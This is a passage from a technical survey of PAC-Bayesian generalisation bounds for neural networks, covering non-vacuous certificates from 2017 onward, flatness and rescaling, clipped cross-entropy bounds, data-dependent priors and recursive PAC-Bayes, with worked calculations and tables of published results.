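When $\lambda$ is fixed and small enough, this goes to zero as $m$ grows. The paper concludes that the bound converges to the risk if $\lambda$ increases with $m$ at a suitable rate. However, the bound does not converge under a fixed Gaussian prior. For large weights, $e^{\lambda v}$ grows like the exponential of $\lambda\|w\|^2$, while the denominator grows only like a power of $\|w\|$. Once $\lambda$ is too large for the Gaussian density to offset this growth, $\Psi$ is infinite for every sample size.

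In the example, this happens at $\lambda=200$, in units of log loss. With unlimited data and $\lambda$ just below 200, the best possible bound is 1.374, which is below the prior's 1.406 but above the best predictor's risk of 1.293. The bound can get closer to that risk only if the prior narrows as the sample grows or gives zero probability to very large weights.

A learner can't reliably estimate the unknown constants from the sample alone. A training set of 10,000 images usually misses the rare image from the earlier example, and then the measured second moment is practically zero, while the true one is 100,000. A guarantee for the estimated moment would need an assumption about a higher moment, which raises the same problem. Some assumptions avoid this problem, such as Haddouche's limits on input length and label size, which can follow from how the data are recorded. Pixel values, for instance,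 have a fixed range.

### Cross-entropy in a deep network

For a deep network, the first obstacle is the Gaussian prior. In a network with three layers of weights, ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by $r$ multiplies the scores by $r^3$, so the cross-entropy on misclassified examples grows like $r^3$. A sample has a positive probability of containing fewer of these examples than expected. On such a sample, $e^{\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))}$ grows like the exponential of a constant times $\lambda r^3$, while the Gaussian density falls only like the exponential of minus a constant times $r^2$. The prior average is therefore infinite for every $\lambda>0$ and every sample size, except in degenerate cases where all examples have the same loss, and the 2015 theorem gives no bound. More layers make the growth faster. With two layers, $\Psi$ is finite only for small $\lambda$.

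The PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bound avoids this problem by averaging over the posterior. It needs a limit on $\Lambda_f(t)$ for the networks that the posterior produces, and the length of the score vector provides one. Suppose inputs have length at most 1, and each of three layers lengthens a vector by at most a factor of 10. The scores then have length at most 1,000, so with ten classes the cross-entropy is at most 1,417. The only property of the data distribution this limit requires is the maximum length of the inputs. In the running example, the bound adds about 227 to the training loss, which is far more than the 2.30 loss of a uniform guess.

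If the average squared loss were known to be at most 1 for every network in the posterior, the added amount would be only 0.32. We cannot establish this from the training data, as the rare image shows. A valid and useful certificate for a deep network's cross-entropy therefore needs a much smaller limit on the loss that holds by construction, and clipping provides one.

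## 2017: the first informative bounds for large networks

The 0-1 loss is never above 1, so a bound on the error rate needs no clipping. The difficulty is keeping the KL divergence well below the number of training examples when the network has many more weights than examples. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy did this by using gradient descent to search for a posterior that gives a small bound. To their knowledge, they obtained the first numerical bounds below 1 for trained networks with more weights than training examples. Alquier cites this success as one reason PAC-Bayesian bounds have recently received attention.

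### Noisy weights in very small networks

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. They imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of the training set, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights and then the network's errors, so that the receiver can work out the correct outputs. The best network is the one with the shortest total message.

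For a weight with posterior $Q$, the sender draws a precise value $w$ from $Q$ and encodes it using a prior $P$. The code length is $-\ln P(w)$ plus a constant for the precision. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, it can repeat the training, recover $Q$, and work out which random bits the sender used to pick $w$. Those bits have length $-\ln Q(w)$ plus the same constant, and subtracting them leaves an average code length of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ for the weight. Hinton and van Camp therefore minimised a squared-error term plus a KL divergence, much as one does when minimising Catoni's bound.

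They tried this on 105 molecules, each described by 128 numbers, with a network of 4 hidden units and 521 weights. On 420 test molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean. Without noise or a penalty the ratio was 0.967, and with ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, it was 0.317. However, the shortest message came from a network that was no better than guessing the mean, which they called "a serious embarrassment". They avoided it by starting with the penalty on the weights at 5% of its full strength and raising it gradually. They did not compute a bound, and their KL term could not have been used unchanged in one, because they fitted the prior to the training data.

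Langford and Caruana computed the bound in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2002). They trained networks with two hidden units on 100 synthetic examples and on 200 examples from a standard benchmark. For each weight, they held the other weights fixed and searched for the noise variance that raised the training error by a target amount (5 percentage points on the first problem, 1 on the second). Adding noise to all the weights at once raised the error by more than the target, so they shrank every variance by a common factor until the total increase matched it. The prior was a Gaussian centred at zero, with a variance chosen from a list covered by a union bound.

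The resulting bounds were below 1 and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best available bound for the network without noise. They were a weak guide to when to stop training, because the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of examples on both problems, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

Testing how much noise each weight tolerates on its own does not scale to networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. A single weight in such a network often has a negligible effect on the training error, so testing the weights one at a time gives almost no information about how much noise they tolerate together.

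### Searching for the posterior

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the sensitivity analysis with optimisation. Their data were the 55,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and their networks were fully connected with ReLU activations. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw initial weights $w_0$ at random, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and train the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. They used batches of 100 images and 20 passes through the data.
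2. Centre a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight and no correlations.
3. Centre a Gaussian prior on $w_0$, with the same variance $\lambda$ for every weight.
4. Adjust the posterior means, the posterior variances and $\lambda$ by gradient descent, with fresh noise in the weights at each of 200,000 steps, to minimise an upper limit on the bound.
5. Round $\lambda$ to a neighbouring value on the grid $0.1\,e^{-j/100}$, where $j=1,2,3,\dots$
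6. Draw 150,000 networks from the posterior, average their training errors, and add a margin for the sampling error.
7. Invert the binary kl to get the certificate.

The objective in step 4 is

$$\hat R_{\log}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+2\ln j+\ln\frac{\pi^2m}{6\delta}}{2(m-1)}},$$

where $\hat R_{\log}$ is the average logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate. The terms with $j$ and $\pi^2/6$ come from the union bound. Grid value number $j$ gets a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$, and these add up to $\delta$ over the infinite grid. The search starts at $\lambda=e^{-6}$, which corresponds to $j\approx370$, and there the freedom to choose $\lambda$ adds only about 12 to the KL divergence.

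The prior can be centred at $w_0$ because the initial weights do not depend on the data. A prior centred at zero would give a much larger divergence. In the smallest network with one hidden layer, the 471,000 initial weights have a total squared length of about 580, so with $\lambda=e^{-6}$ even a posterior centred on those weights would have a divergence of at least 118,000, which makes the bound vacuous. With the prior centred at $w_0$, a weight that doesn't matter for the classification can keep its initial value as its posterior mean and $\lambda$ as its variance, in which case it adds nothing to the divergence.

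Dziugaite and Roy use symmetry to explain why they centre the prior at the random initialisation. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has $600!$ equivalent arrangements. A prior centred at zero gives them all the same density, and a posterior concentrated on one arrangement has a larger KL divergence from that prior than one spread over all of them. Spreading the posterior could reduce the divergence by up to $\ln 600!\approx3{,}242$, but they saw no tractable way to compute the reduction. Random initialisation picks an arrangement before training, and SGD presumably keeps much of it.

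Step 6 uses sampling because nobody can exactly compute the average training error over a Gaussian distribution of networks. With 150,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.01, the margin for sampling error is between 0.001 and 0.002. The PAC-Bayesian bound has a failure probability of 0.025, so each certificate holds with probability 0.965.

### Logistic loss in training, 0-1 loss in the certificate

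Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the predicted label be the sign of the network's output $s$. The logistic loss is

$$\log_2\left(1+e^{-ys}\right).$$

If the network gives label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, this loss is the cross-entropy in bits, so it is never below the 0-1 loss and has a useful gradient. For example, an output of $s = 2$ has a loss of 0.18 if the label is 1 and 3.07 if the label is $-1$.

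The objective in step 4 is thus an upper limit on the square-root bound for the error rate, but it doesn't bound the logistic risk, because the logistic loss is unbounded. The final certificate doesn't contain the logistic loss, because steps 6 and 7 use only counted errors. Since the theorem holds for all posteriors at once, a different surrogate would have led to a different posterior and an equally valid certificate.

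Dziugaite and Roy also merged the ten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, "in order to use standard PAC-Bayes bounds". The theorem does not require this, because with ten classes each image still counts as one error or none. Cross-entropy divided by $\ln2$ is also still an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. They probably merged the classes because these bounds are usually stated for binary classification.

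### The certificates

The table gives the results for six networks trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels. The errors and the bound are for the Gibbs predictor, except in the last column.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence | Training error | Test error | Bound | Test error of the SGD network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 | 0.018 |
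| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.179 | 0.018 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.186 | 0.016 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 | 0.015 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 | 0.013 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 | 0.508 |

In the first row, the grid and the confidence level add about 27 to the divergence of 5,144, and dividing the sum by 54,999 gives 0.094. With a training error of 0.028, inverting the binary kl gives a bound of 0.161. The square-root form gives a considerably looser bound of $0.028+\sqrt{0.094/2}=0.245$, but the divergence is small enough that this is still below the 0.5 of random guessing, and therefore informative.

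That divergence is about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. It also grows slowly with network size. The largest network has about seven times as many weights as the smallest, but its divergence is only 1.5 times as large.

Bounds that depend only on the architecture are vacuous here. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, and for these networks it is at least roughly the number of weights. With 784 pixels per image, 72 hidden units already give more weights than there are training images. Dziugaite and Roy tried a bound based on the size of the learned weights, but during ordinary training it became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data.

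Their own bounds are also loose. The Gibbs predictors have test errors near 0.03, and the bounds are about five to seven times that.

For random labels, the reported 1.352 is only the square-root term and omits the training error of 0.112. Inverting the kl, which never exceeds 1, would have given 0.989, but this is also useless because guessing has an error rate of 0.5. Using the prior itself as the posterior would have given a bound of about 0.52, since its divergence is zero and its training error is near 0.5. The optimiser started from a network that had memorised the labels and did not find a posterior this good. The one it found has a divergence equivalent to 290,000 bits, while listing the 55,000 labels takes 55,000 bits. A large bound from this procedure can therefore result from a failed search as well as from poor generalisation.

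### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

A posterior with a small bound needs a wide region of weight space where the training error stays low. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a similar idea, that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat minimum, a large connected region where the error is roughly constant. They argued, as Hinton and van Camp had, that weights in such a region need less precision and so have a shorter description. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), later experiments linked flatness to training with small batches, although several groups argued that changing the learning rate can compensate for the batch size.

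Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a serious objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by $\alpha>0$ and dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss. For example, suppose the network $f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$ is trained with squared error on a single example with input 1 and label 1. The weights $(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ give the same function and zero loss, but the largest curvature is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. They also proved that, if flatness means the volume of the low-loss region, every minimum of a network with one hidden layer is infinitely flat, except those where a whole layer is zero.

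In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) use the same one-unit network to show that rescaling also affects PAC-Bayesian bounds. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and the posterior's standard deviation for each weight equals the weight's absolute value. The KL divergence is then 1 at $(1,1)$ and 99 at $(10,0.1)$, although both posteriors give the same distribution over functions. The bound at the second point is looser but still valid, whereas flatness alone does not guarantee a bound.

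Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, a paper McAllester co-wrote, replied to the difficulty by separating the two quantities in the bound. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight, and the posterior adds noise $\nu$ of the same variance to the trained weights $w$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[R(f_{w+\nu})]\le\hat R(f_w)+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat R(f_{w+\nu})]-\hat R(f_w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}}+4\sqrt{\frac1m\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)}.$$

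Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms leaves its predicted labels unchanged and reduces the effect of noise of a fixed size. The network then looks flatter, but $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$ is four times as large. If $\sigma$ doubles as well, both terms return to their old values. The bound thus accounts for a change in overall scale, provided one chooses $\sigma$ well, but not for shifting scale from one layer to another, as in the one-unit example.

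Their experiments support using sharpness and norm together. In some comparisons on CIFAR-10, networks trained on random labels were less sharp than networks trained on true labels, but they had larger norms at equal expected sharpness. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the correct labels perfectly, but their test error rose with the number of random labels, and so did the norm at a given sharpness. On MNIST, the joint measure fell as the hidden layer grew to 128 units, but it did not explain why even wider networks generalised well.

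Others looked for measures of flatness that do not change under rescaling. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) derived one from a PAC-Bayesian analysis in *Normalized Flat Minima*. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) gives another, and one version does not change when whole layers or single neurons are rescaled. However, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* describes the general problem as unsolved, because rescaling single neurons can still change flatness measures.

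Rouchouse and colleagues instead minimise the KL divergence over all rescalings of the prior and posterior. This is valid, although it may look like choosing the prior after seeing the data, because the theorem also holds with a divergence between distributions over rescaling-invariant descriptions of the network. That divergence never exceeds the weight-space divergence, whichever rescaling is chosen. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the minimisation typically reduced the divergence by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

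The newest evidence is fairly favourable to combining sharpness with complexity. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 10,000 networks by Jiang and co-authors, in which two measures that merged sharpness and norm into one number had rank correlations with generalisation of only 0.36 and 0.40. Cheng and colleagues instead kept the two separate. They took pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger gap between test and training loss.

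For one type of image classifier without normalisation layers, with the norm of the weights as the complexity measure, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured flatness by curvature at the minimum, but in only 3.4% when they used random noise half as large as each weight. The noise in a PAC-Bayesian posterior also has a finite size, so this favours the bound's notion of flatness over curvature. But when they pooled four architectures, the weight norm failed in 29.9% of pairs even with the larger noise, compared with 2.1% for a norm of the network's outputs. For another architecture, no combination worked well.

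### What follows about gradient descent

Dziugaite and Roy started from the hypothesis that SGD can find a good solution only when it lies in a fairly large region of weight space whose other networks perform almost as well. Their certificates for fully connected networks on two-class MNIST are consistent with this hypothesis, but do not show that SGD has to end up in such a region. The authors leave that question open, and suspect that SGD may have to do so only for tasks on which an error rate near zero is achievable. The theorem also does not refer to SGD, so any other algorithm that returned the same posterior would get the same certificate.

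The certified predictor also differs from the network that SGD returned, because step 4 moves the means. Without this freedom, the bounds would have been weaker. To measure the shift, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 networks from each posterior and found that, for the true labels, the SGD solution was closer to the posterior's centre than all of them. This is a weak test in so many dimensions. With 471,000 weights, a random draw is almost always about 686 standard deviations from the centre, while a solution that differed from the centre by half a standard deviation in every weight would be only 343 away. For random labels, the means moved much further from the SGD solution.

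The SGD networks have about half the test error of the Gibbs predictors, or less, but the bounds apply only to the Gibbs predictors. The bounds also don't correctly rank the six SGD networks by test error. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error, but its Gibbs predictor has the second-highest bound. The network whose Gibbs predictor has the lowest bound ties for the highest test error.

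## From 2018: certifying cross-entropy as well as error rate

The 2017 certificates bound only the error rate, because the logistic loss used in training has no maximum. Someone who relies on a network's probabilities, for example to decide which scans a doctor should check, also needs a guarantee for cross-entropy. Researchers obtained one by capping the loss and made it much tighter by learning the prior from part of the data.

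### Giving cross-entropy a maximum

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, capped the loss by not letting any probability count as less than a chosen $p_{\min}$. If the network gives the correct label probability $p$, its loss is

$$\frac{-\ln\max(p,\,p_{\min})}{\ln(1/p_{\min})}.$$

This loss is 0 when $p=1$ and 1 when $p\le p_{\min}$, so every bound for losses in $[0,1]$ applies. Multiplying such a bound by $\ln(1/p_{\min})$ converts it back to nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. Pérez-Ortiz and her co-authors credit this technique to Dziugaite and Roy's *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018).

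Take ten classes, $p_{\min}=e^{-10}$, 50,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5,000, $\delta=0.05$ and a clipped training loss of 0.1 nats. The largest possible loss is 10 nats, so the rescaled training loss is 0.01. The right-hand side of the binary-kl bound is

$$c=\frac{5{,}000+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{50{,}000}}{0.05}}{50{,}000}=0.1002.$$

The largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.01\|p)\le0.1002$ is 0.128, which gives a bound of 1.28 nats. The square-root form gives $0.01+\sqrt{0.1002/2}=0.234$, or 2.34 nats. Uniform guessing has a loss of 2.30 nats, so only the kl form is informative here.

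The bound applies to the clipped loss, which can be well below the unclipped loss. If the network gives the correct label a probability of $e^{-50}$ on one image in 1,000, those images add 0.05 nats to the unclipped risk but only 0.01 to the clipped risk.

A small change to the network removes this gap. Raise every probability below $p_{\min}$ to $p_{\min}$, then divide all ten by their sum. At least one class already has a probability of 0.1 or more, so the sum is at most $1+9p_{\min}$. The modified network's true cross-entropy therefore exceeds the clipped loss by at most $\ln(1+9p_{\min})$, and its predicted labels are the same. (Some later work instead mixes the predictions with a uniform distribution.) The table varies $p_{\min}$ and keeps the other numbers in the example fixed:

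| $p_{\min}$ | Largest loss (nats) | Bound on clipped loss | Bound on the modified network's cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $e^{-3}\approx0.05$ | 3 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| $e^{-5}\approx0.007$ | 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| $e^{-10}\approx0.00005$ | 10 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| $e^{-20}\approx0.000000002$ | 20 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Raising $p_{\min}$ narrows the range of the loss and gives a smaller bound, but the loss then follows the true loss less closely and penalises confident mistakes less. The network also learns nothing from an image if it gives the correct label a probability below $p_{\min}$, because the gradient is then zero. Pérez-Ortiz and her co-authors found that values above 0.01 distorted the loss and led to higher training loss. They used $10^{-5}$, which makes the largest loss 11.5 nats.

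### Training on the bound

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained Gaussian distributions over weights by gradient descent on the bound itself, with clipped cross-entropy as the training loss. They compared three objectives, each an explicit upper limit on the binary-kl bound. With $c$ for the right-hand side of that bound, as above, they are

$$f_{\text{classic}}=\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac c2},\qquad f_{\text{quad}}=\left(\sqrt{\hat R(Q)+\frac c2}+\sqrt{\frac c2}\right)^2,$$

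$$f_{\text{lambda}}=\frac{\hat R(Q)}{1-\lambda/2}+\frac{c}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)},\qquad0<\lambda<2.$$

The first objective comes from Pinsker's inequality. The second, $f_{\text{quad}}$, uses $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge(p-q)^2/2p$, which is tighter when the risk is below 1/4, and solves the resulting quadratic for $\sqrt p$. The third replaces the square root in that quadratic with a straight line, and training adjusts $\lambda$ along with $Q$. At the best $\lambda$, the third objective equals $f_{\text{quad}}$, so any differences between their results presumably come from imperfect optimisation. A fourth objective, $f_{\text{bbb}}$, comes from earlier work on Bayesian neural networks and adds $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/m$ to the training loss, with $\eta$ chosen by trial.

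As in 2017, the objective affects which posterior training finds, but not whether the certificate is valid. Each loss has its own certificate, computed in the same way as Dziugaite and Roy's.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, observed that what matters in training is the direction of the objective's gradient, which depends on how heavily it weighs training loss against $c$. They proved a new explicit bound, $\hat R+c+\sqrt{2\hat Rc}$, and also derived the gradient of the exact kl inversion, so that training needs no explicit formula at all. For the worked example, these are the bounds and the relative weights:

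| Objective | Bound (nats) | Effect of training loss relative to that of $c$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $f_{\text{classic}}$ | 2.34 | 0.90 |
| $f_{\text{quad}}$ | 2.20 | 0.95 |
| $\hat R+c+\sqrt{2\hat Rc}$ | 1.55 | 2.65 |
| Exact inversion | 1.28 | 2.68 |

In this example, the two older objectives give the KL divergence almost three times the relative weight it should have, so they keep the posterior too close to the prior. The new formula has nearly the right ratio, although its value is still too high. The excess weight in the older objectives may explain why practitioners often multiply the KL term by a factor below 1, but that factor can also be too small. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried a very small one on a convolutional network for MNIST, the network's test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but its error-rate certificate rose from 0.217 to 0.282.

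The best objective for one loss is not always the best for the other. In García-Pérez and colleagues' experiments, training on cross-entropy with the new formula gave better error-rate certificates than training with the exact gradient.

### The certificates for both losses

The table gives results for $f_{\text{quad}}$ with Gaussian weights. The cross-entropy certificates are in nats, obtained by multiplying the published values by 11.5. The last column is the Gibbs predictor's error rate on test images.

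| Network | Data used for the prior | Cross-entropy certificate | Error-rate certificate | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 2.34 | 0.3155 | 0.0921 |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 1.67 | 0.2165 | 0.0513 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.17 | 0.0279 | 0.0202 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.09 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 1.17 | 0.2502 | 0.2137 |
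| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 70% | 0.76 | 0.1832 | 0.1568 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.87 | 0.1806 | 0.1463 |

In the first row, a single training run produced an informative error-rate certificate, far below the 0.9 of random guessing, but a vacuous cross-entropy certificate, slightly above the 2.30 of uniform guessing. For this network, $f_{\text{classic}}$ gave an informative cross-entropy certificate of 2.01 nats and a slightly worse error-rate certificate of 0.3304. On CIFAR-10, the 15-layer network has the lowest error-rate certificate, but the 13-layer network has the lowest cross-entropy certificate.

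The certificates with learned priors may be slightly too low. For the MNIST convolutional network, the published training error is 0.0127 and the divergence per example is 0.0001. With the 30,000 images left for the bound, these figures give a certificate of about 0.0162. The published 0.0155 matches a calculation with all 60,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 figures show the same pattern. If the KL divergence was also divided by the full sample size, the correct certificate for the 15-layer network would be about 0.21 instead of 0.18.

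The certificates were useful for choosing settings within a family of networks. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, with different learning rates, prior widths and dropout rates, lower error-rate certificates corresponded to lower test errors for the Gibbs predictor. The researchers therefore chose their settings by certificate and needed no validation set. This search requires a union bound, but even 42 million combinations would add only 17.6 to the KL divergence.

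### Priors learned from part of the data

Learning the prior lowered the convolutional network's certificate on MNIST from 0.2165 to 0.0155. A prior must not depend on the data in the bound, but it may depend on other data. The training set can therefore be split into $S_1$ and $S_2$, with the prior chosen using only $S_1$. Given $S_1$, the prior is fixed and $S_2$ is still an i.i.d. sample, so the theorem applies to $S_2$. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states explicitly that the bound then uses the training loss on $S_2$ and has the size of $S_2$ in the denominator. The posterior may still depend on all the training data.

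*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls a prior chosen without data "a wild guess" about the posterior. With a Gaussian prior centred on the random initial weights, the KL divergence includes the squared distance between the initial and trained weights, divided by twice the prior variance. Centring the prior on weights trained on $S_1$ removes most of that distance. For the MNIST convolutional network, this reduced the divergence from about 6,200 to less than 10.

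Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for computing the bound. If half the data is used to learn the prior, the bound's denominator halves, so the learned prior has to reduce the divergence by more than half to tighten the bound. Amiran Ambroladze and co-authors, who proposed the split in 2007, found that it did not always do so.

Others tried to avoid this drawback. The 2018 paper by Dziugaite and Roy allows a prior trained on all the data if the training is differentially private, meaning that changing one example barely changes the distribution of its output. The bound then needs only a small correction. However, their noisy gradient method satisfies this condition only in the limit of infinitely long training, and they had no guarantee for a finite run. Their best certificate on MNIST was 0.21, for a predictor with 12% test error. Alquier describes another approach, due to Catoni,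 which starts from a prior that gives more weight to predictors with low true risk. The theorem allows this because the true risk depends on the data distribution and not on the sample. Nobody can compute this prior, but Catoni showed how to replace the true risk with the training loss. Alquier knew of no application to neural networks.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, proved that a learned prior can give a tighter bound than even the best data-free prior. For a bound that is linear in the KL divergence, the best data-free prior is the average posterior over all possible training sets, which only someone who knew the data distribution could choose. The paper constructs a problem where this prior gives a vacuous bound while a learned prior gives an informative one.

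In their problem, a linear classifier is trained in one pass over 100 examples, and the $t$-th example changes the weights by $1/t$ times its input. Most input coordinates are pure noise. The first example adds 100 times as much noise to the weights as the last, and the first 24 examples account for 98% of the noise variance. No data-free prior can predict that noise, and the bound with such a prior is above 1. A prior that depends on the first 24 examples includes almost all of the noise, and the bound computed on the other 76 is about 0.15.

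Gradient descent on real networks showed a similar pattern. The researchers ran it twice from the same initial weights, once on all the data and once on a fraction, using the same examples first in both runs. The two runs ended with much closer weights than independent runs did, so most of the unpredictable variation arises early in training. The researchers then centred the posterior on the weights from ordinary training and obtained a bound of about 0.11 on MNIST, compared with 0.46 for the best previously published bound. The bound was looser when they trained to a lower training error, which suggests that the last part of training moves the weights in ways the prior cannot predict. When they optimised the posterior as well, a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of about 0.20 and a bound of about 0.23, while ordinary training gave an error rate of about 0.16.

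### Is this just a held-out test?

If the prior is trained on $S_1$ and the posterior barely differs from it, the certificate is close to an ordinary test of the prior on $S_2$. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) call the procedure an "unduly complex way to get test bounds", and point out that the resulting bounds are not even the tightest available. García-Pérez and her co-authors leave learned priors out of their study for the same reason.

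The published results support the objection. On MNIST, the network at the centre of the convolutional prior and the final Gibbs predictor both have a test error of 1.04%. If the prior's network also misclassifies 1.04% of the 30,000 images in $S_2$, inverting the binary kl for this single network at the same confidence gives an upper bound of 0.0120, compared with the PAC-Bayesian certificate of 0.0155. For the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 0.157, compared with the lowest PAC-Bayesian certificate of 0.167.

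The posterior did improve on the prior when the 9-layer prior had only half the data. With $f_{\text{lambda}}$, the error rate fell from 25.2% for the prior's network to 23.1%. But the divergence rose so much that the certificate was 0.373, while a held-out test of the prior's network would have given a certificate of about 0.259.

Dziugaite and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They agree that anyone who only wants the tightest bound should train on most of the data and test on the rest. But they wanted to understand why training generalises, and a held-out test only certifies that it did. A bound that becomes informative once the prior depends on early examples at least shows where the unpredictable variation arises.

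Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that this explains much. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayesian bounds, the smallest value any posterior can reach depends only on how the training loss is distributed under the prior. The architecture and the geometry of weight space affect that value only through this distribution. A good bound therefore requires a prior that already gives enough probability to good networks. If the prior is learned, we still have to explain why training on $S_1$ produced such a prior, which is the original question about generalisation with a smaller training set.

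Their example shows that a PAC-Bayesian bound can still do much better than a test of the prior. Suppose the prior is split evenly between two classifiers, and on 500 examples one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. A Gibbs predictor drawn from the prior errs on 25% of the examples. The posterior can put nearly all its weight on the better classifier with a KL divergence from the prior of at most $\ln2$, and its bound is 0.062. A prior with all its weight on a single classifier with a 10% error rate gives a bound of 0.155, although its average error is lower than that of the evenly split prior. So a learned prior is most useful if it leaves a choice between classifiers that can be settled on the remaining data with a small KL divergence. The narrow priors behind the best neural-network certificates leave very little choice.

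Holding out test examples does more harm when data are scarce, because it leaves fewer for training. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compares PAC-Bayesian bounds with test-set bounds on small synthetic classification problems with one input. The PAC-Bayesian bounds were competitive with the test bound that inverts the binary kl, but looser than the exact one, which uses binomial probabilities directly. The two test bounds differ noticeably in small samples. With one error on 20 test examples and 95% confidence, inverting the kl gives an upper limit of 0.255 on the error rate, and the binomial calculation gives 0.216. The paper concludes that PAC-Bayes would need a new proof technique to match the exact bound.

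### Using the data more than once

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to use $S_1$ in the bound as well as in the prior. They write the risk of the posterior $Q$ in terms of the risk of the learned prior $P_1$:

$$R(Q)=\big[R(Q)-\gamma R(P_1)\big]+\gamma R(P_1),$$

with $\gamma$ fixed at 1/2 in their experiments. The learned prior is itself a posterior relative to some data-free prior $P_0$, and a posterior may depend on the data in its bound. A bound on $R(P_1)$ can therefore use all the examples, including those that trained $P_1$. Only the bracket needs fresh data, and it's easier to bound because the two predictors tend to err on the same images, so the difference varies less than either loss.

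The binary-kl bound cannot exploit this low variance directly because, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, it does not account for the variance of a loss that takes more than two values. With $\gamma=1/2$, the difference on one image is $-1/2$, 0, 1/2 or 1. Wu and colleagues split it into three binary variables, which indicate whether it is at least 0, at least 1/2 and at least 1. They bound each with the binary kl and add up the results.

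The construction can be repeated, with each posterior becoming the prior for the next stage. An eight-stage run on MNIST used 469 images in the first stage and 30,000 in the last. The bound fell from 0.612 after the first stage to 0.158 after the last. Of that final bound, 0.074 came from the bracket and 0.083 from half the previous bound of 0.166. The final predictor had a test error of 9.7%.

The baseline with an ordinary learned prior had a bound of 0.408, and a second baseline, which also bounded the difference from a reference network, had a bound of 0.192. But the first baseline's test error was 37%, which is very poor for MNIST. Pérez-Ortiz and her co-authors had reached a certificate of 0.028 with an ordinary split, for a fully connected network with 2% test error. The experiments show that recursion helps under one training procedure, but not yet that it improves on the best certificates.

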